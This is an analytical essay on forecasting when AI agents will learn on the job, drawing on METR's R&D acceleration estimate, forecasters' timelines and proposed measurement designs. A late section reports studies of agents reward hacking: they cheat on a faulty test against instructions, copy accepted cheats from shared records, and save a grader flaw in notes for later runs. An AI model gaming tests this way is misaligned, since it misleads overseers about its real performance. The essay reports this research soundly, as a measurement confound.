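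A small survey of AI safety researchers in 2026 found little agreement. Five of seven gave less than a 50% chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years, and three of those gave less than 30%. But four of six gave more than a 50% chance that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners, and three of those gave more than 70%. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that can do, without help, the tasks that account for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.

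The second answer doesn't mean that transformative AI needs continual learning. Learning could arrive first, or at the same time, because researchers are working on both. There were also very few answers, and they spanned 70 percentage points on each forecasting question, so the majorities mean little. One respondent's comment is more useful because it shows how much a forecast can depend on the question's wording. This person gave 40% to widespread agents within three years, but would have given about 65% to working prototypes that cost, reliability or security kept out of wide use.

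### Did Douglas's forecast come true?

Douglas's forecast runs to the end of 2026, so it can soon be scored. Claude's tested notes and the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores both count in his favour. Someone who wants an agent to remember how a company's database works could reasonably call this satisfying.

Under Patel's definition, Douglas's prediction was too early. Nobody has shown that a model can work for a video channel for six months and come to understand it as a human editor would. As of early December, the fairest verdict is that Douglas was right about the direction and much of the progress on facts and procedures, but models have not solved on-the-job learning as employers would understand it.

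It is hard to be more exact because the forecast doesn't specify how well a model must learn, whether its weights must change or who must be satisfied. "Probably" could also mean 55% or 90%, and a miss would count much more heavily against a 90% forecast. In an earlier interview with Patel, Douglas and his colleague Trenton Bricken made a more specific forecast about computer use, which anyone with a small business could check. They expected that by the end of 2026, a user could tell an AI to do their taxes, and it would search email and shopping orders, collect receipts, request missing invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the return.

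If Douglas's forecast turned out somewhat early, that would fit the recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and AI researchers had mostly expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. This rule may not apply to Douglas, who is a researcher and was forecasting a year ahead. If it did, a satisfying solution would come between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028.

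### METR's estimate of faster research

Kokotajlo's argument depends on AI speeding up research, and the best outside measurement of that speedup so far came in November 2026. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computation, staff numbers and AI use.

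METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence comes mainly from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. That score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

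Other ways of analysing the same scores give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from every developer gives 1.4. METR suggests the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors probably helped start it in late 2025. Readers can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. If poor on-the-job learning were slowing research at Anthropic, the public version might not show it.

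The estimate also surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was less surprised, because Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

If METR is right, AI has made a large difference to research before anyone has shown that models learn on the job as people do. This is evidence that automated research is fairly unlikely to need such learning, but it is weaker than it looks for two reasons. First, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, and the remaining human work may be the part that depends on long experience. Second, Anthropic's agents may already learn more on the job than outsiders realise. One respondent to the 2026 survey suggested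 that agents inside AI companies share a great deal through code and skill files.

Benchmark scores could rise twice as fast while improvement across tasks rose at its old rate, or not at all, so the doubling doesn't measure learning. Lorica (2026) makes a broader version of this point in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, noting that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not carry over to complex real work.

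### The shortened forecasts

On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) named the assessment as their largest single source of evidence. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that speedup by November.

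All of them now think a *superhuman AI researcher* will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. At roughly that point, a company would rather keep its automated researchers and no people than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

The group had revised its assessments in both directions over the previous year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, the group estimated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario.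 The February and November figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. Even so, given these revisions, a forecaster should be wary of relying on the exact month in any of the updates.

The November update combines several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Linear trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
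| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in software speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI improving AI | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, limited to cases that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The update's summary doesn't mention continual learning, and none of the methods, as described there, has a separate term for it. The forecasts became shorter because research seemed to be speeding up even without models that improve on the job.

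On-the-job learning still affects the results indirectly. The speed-up that staff report and the share of research that Anthropic has automated both come from a real workplace, so they already reflect whatever agents fail to learn there. Adjusting the forecast dates again for this weakness would count it twice.

The trend in research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, is more open to Patel's objection because people acquire much of this skill through long experience. The extrapolation assumes that models will keep improving at the recent rate, whether through training or experience. If training can improve this skill only up to a point, the trend will flatten before it reaches the level of the best human researchers. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously should discount this trend, and discount the workplace trends less or not at all.

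The forecast for all white-collar work makes a stronger assumption about learning. If superhuman AI researchers arrive sometime in 2027, and by the end of that year AI can do even the jobs that depend on years of experience, then good on-the-job learning or a substitute for it has to follow within months. Lifland and colleagues must therefore think one of these is likely to arrive once research is automated, with a probability much closer to 0.9 than to 0.4.

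### Would automated research bring learning with it?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a way to estimate how quickly that could happen. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve because developers use more computation and because researchers find better algorithms. If computation keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Where algorithms supplied a share s of the earlier progress, the required speed-up is:

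speed-up in algorithms = (1 + s) / s

This gives 3 if algorithms accounted for half of the earlier progress and 2.5 if they accounted for two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas, so making researchers faster speeds up discoveries by less. In the simplest model, where labour and computation matter equally, discoveries grow with the square root of labour. Speeding up algorithmic progress 2 to 3 times then requires researchers to be 4 to 9 times faster. Because the easiest ideas are found first, Cotra raises the present figure to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

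The same model can be applied to the four years between Kokotajlo's date and Patel's. If a better learning method needs four years of research at the old pace, researchers working ten times as fast would find it in about 15 months (48 months divided by the square root of 10). To find it within a year, they would have to work at least 16 times as fast. That speedup isn't far above present estimates, and fully automated research could easily exceed it. So Kokotajlo's expectation is plausible if research on learning resembles other research on algorithms.

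It may be slower, for several reasons. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computation would stop any large speed-up, but a shortage could still come a little later. Davidson also notes that some algorithms may work only at larger scales. Self-distillation may be one of them, since it worked better on larger models. Automated researchers might have to wait for large training runs to find out whether such a method works.

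Feedback from real jobs also takes time. Researchers can test in an afternoon whether an agent remembers a table's columns, but to test whether it understands a finance director's priorities after six months, they need either six months with a finance director or an adequate simulation of one. Six months of real work would use up half of the year that Kokotajlo allows. Simulation is easier for tasks with clear answers than for those that depend on taste or office politics, where better learning would be most valuable.

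For remote work in general, a chance of about 0.7 that on-the-job improvement arrives once research is automated seems more defensible than 0.4 or 0.9, though this is a judgment. With the other inputs unchanged, it gives a forecast of 51%, a discount of 15%. For the single job that depends on years of experience, the same 0.7 gives 44%, but the chance should probably be lower there because that job demands more of the learner.

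## Which measurements would give early warning

The 0.7 chance that automated research would bring better learning is a judgment, and forecasters should revise it as evidence comes in. A benchmark score can change within days of a new model's release, while a fall in the number of mistakes an accounts department has to correct would take months to appear. However, the fall in mistakes would be more direct evidence about jobs.

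### The UK AI Security Institute's indicators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has published a list of signs that AI is getting closer to automating most cognitive work. Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trajectories*, drew on published research, expert interviews and a workshop to choose eight indicators, and appraised the evidence for each as of September 2025. A summary, AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, discusses six weaknesses and what progress on each might look like:

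| Weakness | Possible evidence of progress |
|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | Wins in contests with human judges, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer tasks completed on METR's tests, and a similar trend outside software |
| Complex environments | Success in field tests, such as running a vending machine at a profit |
| Reliability | Better scores on long chains of reasoning, and fewer false statements |
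| Adaptability | Better use of context, or models that adapt their own weights |
| Original insight | More AI hypotheses that hold up, and AI papers in leading journals |

AISI uses "adaptability" to mean learning on the job, which it says requires a model to absorb a lot about a role and its objectives. Some of the experts thought artificial general intelligence would be impossible without continual learning, even though AISI mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough.

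AISI names two existing benchmarks for adaptability, LoCoMo and LongMemEval. LoCoMo tests how accurately a model recalls long conversations, which doesn't show whether the model gets better at its work. AISI also suggests watching for methods that let models update their own weights, such as SEAL, which it says could be a "leading indicator", especially once they move from laboratory demonstrations into real use.

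By that measure, little had visibly changed by late 2026, since developers had announced no major product that updates its weights from each customer's work. But learning through notes had moved from research into products, which a forecaster who watched only for weight updates would have missed. In May, Anthropic announced a "dreaming" feature for hosted agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). Six months later, Anthropic reported large gains from saved notes on the database task.

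It is therefore safer to measure whether experience improves later work, however the agent learns. Testers can now do this much better than in September 2025, because Continual Learning Bench and later studies compare an agent with a copy without its experience. Weight updates are still worth watching, since they might teach skills that nobody can write down.

### How far a signal should move a forecast

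*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking specific indicators because forecasting methods have serious limitations. It also notes, as a reason for caution, that AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached the top of benchmarks that their designers expected to last for years. Yet a model that passes an accountancy examination may still be unable to run an accounts department.

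How much a signal should change a forecast depends on two rates. The hit rate is the chance of seeing the signal if the predicted event is on its way, and the false-alarm rate is the chance of seeing it if the event is not. The forecast after a signal is:

P(event | signal) = (prior × hit rate) / [prior × hit rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate]

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that agents will learn an office's unwritten preferences within two years, and a benchmark for this ability has a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. In 100 such cases, the ability would arrive in 30, and the benchmark would give a signal in 24 of them. It would also give a false signal in 14 of the other 70. A signal therefore raises the chance to 24 in 38, or about 63%. If the false-alarm rate were 50%, there would be 35 false signals, and a signal would raise the chance only to about 41%.

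| False-alarm rate | Forecast before the test | After a signal | After no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 63% | 10% |
| 50% | 30% | 41% | 15% |

Two independent signals, each with a false-alarm rate of 20%, would raise the forecast to 87%. Signals are rarely independent in practice, however. If a developer trains its model on many puzzles of one style, the model may do well on two benchmarks only because it has practiced that style, and the second result then adds very little evidence.

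Economists can estimate these rates for building permits from decades of records. Forecasters can only guess them for on-the-job learning, because the ability they are waiting for hasn't arrived yet. Testers can still lower the false-alarm rate by choosing a good comparison, and forecasters can write down in advance what result would count. Otherwise, forecasters may be tempted to decide after each new model that the score was almost high enough, or that the test was too easy.

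### Measurements, from earliest to latest

The table lists the six measurements roughly in the order they would change. The thresholds are proposals, and a forecaster could defend stricter or looser ones. A "wiped copy" is the same system without its earlier experience.

| Measurement | Procedure | Comparison | Result that would count as arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on tasks with a hidden structure | Run the agent through new, unpublished sequences | A wiped copy, and capable people | At least half of people's gain in every domain |
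| Gain per example of feedback | Give 1, 3, 10 and 30 comments, then set new work | A copy that gets no comments, and newcomers who get the same ones | The agent needs at most twice as many comments as a newcomer |
| Retention | Retest after four weeks of other work, then change a third of the facts and test again | The agent's gain just after learning, and a wiped copy | The agent keeps 90% of its gain on unchanged facts and beats the wiped copy on changed ones within ten tasks |
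| Transfer | Give the agent related work that it has never done | Copies with equal experience of unrelated work, or with none | At least half of the original gain carries over |
| Learning curve beside new employees | Give both the same job and guidance for six months, with blind marking | Newly hired people, and a wiped copy | The agent improves as much as the median new employee and ends at least as good |
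| Corrections and cost by age of deployment | Record every human correction and the full cost of each task | A wiped copy on randomly chosen tasks | After six months, half as many corrections as the wiped copy, at no higher cost |

Continual Learning Bench already has a procedure for measuring gain. It matters that the threshold requires gains in every domain, because in June the average gains in poker and the survival studies were slightly negative. Anthropic's later gains on the database task would not be enough by themselves. They were also a smaller advance than a comparison with June's leading system suggests, since Claude Code had already gained 43.6% on that task, according to Asawa and colleagues.

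Human performance is a better point of comparison than the official maximum. The tasks should also be new, so that developers can't have trained on them. Expert review need not make this very expensive. Each round of review for Continual Learning Bench took two or three experts an average of just over two hours each.

If the finance director comments once a week, an agent that needs 20 comments to learn a preference takes about five months, while a newcomer who needs 10 takes about ten weeks. The testers should invent the preferences so that the model can't have learned them in training.

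The comments should also be vague enough to require some inference. Current models can immediately obey a comment like "list the exceptions first," but that shows only that they follow instructions. Many managers say things more like "This list isn't much use to me," and the agent has to work out what the director wants from several such remarks.

The agent needs other work during a four-week wait, so that its context window fills, its notes multiply, and compaction or consolidation could lose information. Without that work, the wait tests very little, because stored files don't degrade over time. Asawa and colleagues reported in June that ACE and plain context with GPT-5.4 showed virtually no stability. Nearly all of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions, and they lost information when the conditions changed.

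Testers also have to make sure that some facts become false. In the spectrum-monitoring task, more radio channels become active at each stage, up to 13. But the correct answer includes all 13 from the beginning, so an agent can do well by adding to its notes and never deleting anything. That habit is harmful when facts change, as in the experiment Bronsdon cites, where an agent with an append-only memory did worse than one with no memory.

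A test of transfer might give the bookkeeping agent a month on supplier accounts and then move it to employees' expense claims. It should do better on the claims if it has learned how the firm codes its costs. But an agent can also improve by learning to use its own tools, which accounted for some of the small model's improvement on unseen puzzles. The copy with unrelated experience controls for this. In the small model's case, a copy that had practised on unrelated puzzles would also have learned to use the tools, so subtracting its score would have isolated the rest of the improvement.

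### Comparing agents with new employees

METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers covered only the first hours in a new codebase, but learning a job takes months. A firm with many similar offices could place twenty AI agents in some of them and twenty new accountants in others, give both groups the same documents and let colleagues answer their questions. Every two weeks, outside accountants would mark samples of the work without knowing who had done it.

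The threshold includes final quality because an agent can improve a lot and still do poor work. But an agent that starts at an expert's level may have no room to improve, so it would miss the threshold even though the firm would gladly use it. A forecaster should then conclude that the job doesn't need on-the-job learning, and move on to jobs that might.

This comparison is the most relevant to Patel's argument, but also one of the slowest. Developers release new models so often that a six-month trial could finish after its model had become obsolete. If the researchers replaced the model halfway through, they couldn't separate what it learned on the job from improvements in training. They would have to keep the old model and treat their result as a lower bound for newer ones, unless they could afford to start a new group with each release.

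A firm that already uses agents can get some of the same information from its own records. In *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, Lorica recommends running a wiped copy alongside the agent and tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. Commercial software makes this fairly practical. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memories as files that developers can export or restore to an earlier state, with a log of every change. A firm could send a random tenth of its tasks to a copy of the agent with an empty memory and record how many corrections each version needed.

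The cost should include the time people spend on corrections and the computation used for memory. If each correction takes ten minutes of an employee's time at $60 an hour, reducing corrections from 20 to 10 per 100 tasks saves $1 per task. If consolidation and longer prompts add $1.50 per task, the firm loses $0.50 per task by keeping the agent's memory, even though the agent has learned to work with fewer corrections.

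### Looking inside AI companies

Some of these changes may appear first at the companies that build the models. Their staff can use new models before customers do and know how to set up an agent's notes and tools. Software also gives fast feedback, because a failed test reveals a problem within minutes.

In interviews from around August 2025, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) asked researchers what evidence would considerably change their views on automated research. Coding ability came up eight times and productivity three times. One participant suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive. Two mentioned a company deciding to keep its models internal to gain a competitive advantage in research.

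Such a decision would delay most of the measurements above. If a company had a model that learned well and used it internally for nine months before releasing it, public benchmarks and customers' records would show nothing until the release. Outsiders would have to depend on the company's disclosures, or on visits like METR's to Anthropic in October 2026.

The most useful addition to such a visit would be a small experiment. The company could take a few hundred recent tasks that its agents had completed using months of notes and skill files, and rerun them without that material. It would need to restore the code to its state before each task so that the agents couldn't find the answers on disk. If engineers had to correct the second set of results twice as often, the agents' experience would clearly be helping.

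A positive result inside an AI company would raise the forecast for software work more than for other jobs, because an agent that learns from a thousand test results a day may learn very little in a job where feedback comes as a weekly comment.

### How many tasks a test needs

Small tests can easily miss a useful gain. Suppose a tester wants to detect a gain of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pair consists of one task done with experience and the same task done without it. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the number of independent pairs required is:

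n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3² / 0.05² ≈ 280

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a true gain of 0.05 at 80%. Detecting a gain half as large would take four times as many pairs. Under the same assumptions, about 21 independent pairs would be enough to detect Opus 5.5's larger gain of 0.183 on the database task.

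Seven runs of the 40-question database task are not enough to replace 280 independent pairs, because questions in the same run are correlated. If the agent writes a false note after the third question, its scores may suffer on the next twenty. A standard correction multiplies the required number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs in a run and ρ is the correlation between them. With 40 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, the tester needs 4.9 times as many pairs, or about 35 runs. With a correlation of 0.3, the tester needs about 90 runs.

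A general claim about how well an agent learns databases also requires many different ones, because running the same database 35 times would only show how reliably the agent learns that one. At the rate of the Continual Learning Bench reviews, experts would need between 150 and 225 hours to check 35 new databases once. That would be a modest expense for a large laboratory but a considerable one for an academic group.

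Testing many systems makes a false alarm more likely. If none of twelve systems learns anything, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a false gain, there is about a 26% chance that at least one will. A gain reported for the best of the twelve is therefore weaker evidence than the same gain in a system the testers chose in advance.

A recent study of cheating by AI agents, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), is a good model for planning such tests. Vaid ran 17 experiments and chose the sample size for each beforehand by simulating results from the rates in an earlier experiment. Most conditions had 84 agents, usually six attempts at each of 14 problems, and the analysis compared agents working on the same problem. Vaid also recorded a predicted range for each result before the experiment began, which makes it harder to claim afterwards that a surprising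 result was expected.

### Improvement that isn't learning

Suppose a firm's staff corrected 30 of every 100 accounts in January, when its bookkeeping agent started, and 12 of every 100 in September. The firm also ran a copy of the agent without its stored experience on a random sample of September's accounts, and the staff corrected 20 of every 100. The agent's stored experience therefore accounts for only 8 of the 18 fewer corrections per 100 accounts, and the other 10 had other causes.

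One likely cause is a change of model. A provider may update the model behind a product without the customer noticing, and all the customer's agents then improve at once. Comparing old and new deployments in the same month helps, because both have the new model. The comparison can still mislead, since firms that adopted agents early may have more skilled staff or simpler accounts.

The staff may also have learned to give clearer instructions, but this effect cancels out if the wiped copy receives the same instructions. The wipe should therefore remove only what the agent has saved and leave the files that people wrote. The random assignment must also be hidden from the staff, who might otherwise explain more to a copy they know has been wiped.

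Corrections can also fall because people stop checking. After six months of mostly good work from the agent, an employee may approve accounts at a glance. If the employee trusts both versions equally, they will correct the wiped copy less often too, and the difference between the two shrinks even if the agent has learned. A second person should thoroughly check a small sample from each version, so that the count includes mistakes that nobody corrected.

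Tuning a model to a benchmark can distort the measured gain from experience in either direction. If a developer trains the model on the test's own database, the model scores higher without experience and has less left to learn, so the gain may fall. Training it to take notes on many similar databases raises the gain, though the model may be no better at learning anything else. A tester can check for this by adding a kind of task that no benchmark has used before.

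Comparing an agent with a wiped copy doesn't separate learned cheating from real improvement. The agent may find a way to satisfy the grader without doing the work, store it in memory, and use it on later tasks. The wiped copy has no record of the trick, so cheating widens the gap between their scores just as real improvement would.

Vaid's experiments show how large this effect can be. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, and instructions not to write code specifically to pass it. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When a shared record contained only honest work, 4% of the agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted. Someone who used the test results as a score would have seen success rise from 4% to 94% and might have reported that the agents had improved greatly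 by learning from experience.

Agents in the same study also repeated what looked like their own cheating. When the record presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it presented the cheat as a teammate's. After an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of the cheats, a smaller share of the agents that saw them cheated, but 34% still did.

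Cheating sometimes carried over to new problems. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, where the record was empty. The rate was 32% among agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, none of the 3,055 agents that attempted a second problem cheated on it. The evidence that cheating lasts beyond one conversation is therefore weak.

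Agents can still spread a trick by saving it in notes. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes an agent that found a flaw in a grader and recorded it for future runs. According to tbreak, a group with 37 genuine solutions then "solved" the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes.

Models differ greatly in this respect. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved test hack in a software project and ran Claude Code on the project 200 times. No run copied or removed the hack. This fits Vaid's result for Claude fairly well, although Mawer contrasts it with Vaid's 94% figure.

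Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. That works for code, where a tester can write more tests than the agent sees. For a list of exceptions or a video edit, a careful person can examine a sample of the finished work instead. A sudden jump in the score is a good reason to check it, since an agent usually learns a workplace gradually but can suddenly learn a trick that raises the score.

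### How far economic data may trail

Statistics on AI adoption are easy to find but differ widely because they count different things. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares figures from the US Census Bureau, the payments company Ramp and the consultancy McKinsey. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) is based on a survey of employees instead of firms. The table's Census row uses Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which gives figures for all industries as well as healthcare.

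| Source | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | US employees who say they use AI at work daily | 16% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Census Bureau | US businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Ramp | US businesses in Ramp's records that paid for AI that month | 55.9% (September 2026) |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% (May to June 2026) |

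FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the Ramp figure as more than half of all businesses. That is too broad, because Ramp's data cover only the firms in its own payment records. McKinsey's sample leans towards large organisations, as 36% of its respondents work for one with more than $1 billion in revenue.

A change in a survey's wording can look like a change in AI use. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that reported AI use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. Between those dates, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and started asking about its use in any business function, so the two figures are not comparable. The question then stayed the same while reported use rose to about 40% by October. From 19 October,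 the survey asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", which may cause another break in the series.

None of these figures shows whether AI improves with experience. A business counts as a user whether one person there drafts an email with a chatbot or agents have kept its accounts for a year. If those agents began to learn twice as well, the business would still be counted the same way.

Measures of AI's effects come closer to giving early warning, but they change slowly. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Light use may be part of the reason, since executives who used AI themselves averaged only 1.5 hours a week. In McKinsey's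 2026 survey, 37% of respondents reported some effect on operating profit, no higher than the year before.

The executives expected AI to have larger effects over the next three years, raising productivity by 1.4% and reducing employment by 0.7%. Changes that small and gradual would be hard to distinguish from normal economic fluctuations. Employees in the same study disagreed even about the direction of the employment effect, expecting a 0.5% increase.

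A large improvement can be invisible in national figures. Suppose a quarter of firms use AI and give a tenth of their work to agents, and that better learning makes this work 20% cheaper. If the firms are of average size, costs across the economy fall by 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.5%. The bookkeeping firm would notice the saving within a few months, but a statistician might need several years of national data to be confident that costs had fallen.

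ChatGPT became public in late 2022, and more than three years later most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues still saw no effect on productivity. If better on-the-job learning followed the same course, a clear laboratory result at the end of 2026 might not show up in productivity statistics until 2030 or later. The delay could also be shorter, because many firms already pay for AI, and an agent that learned their procedures by itself would remove one reason they have used it for so little.
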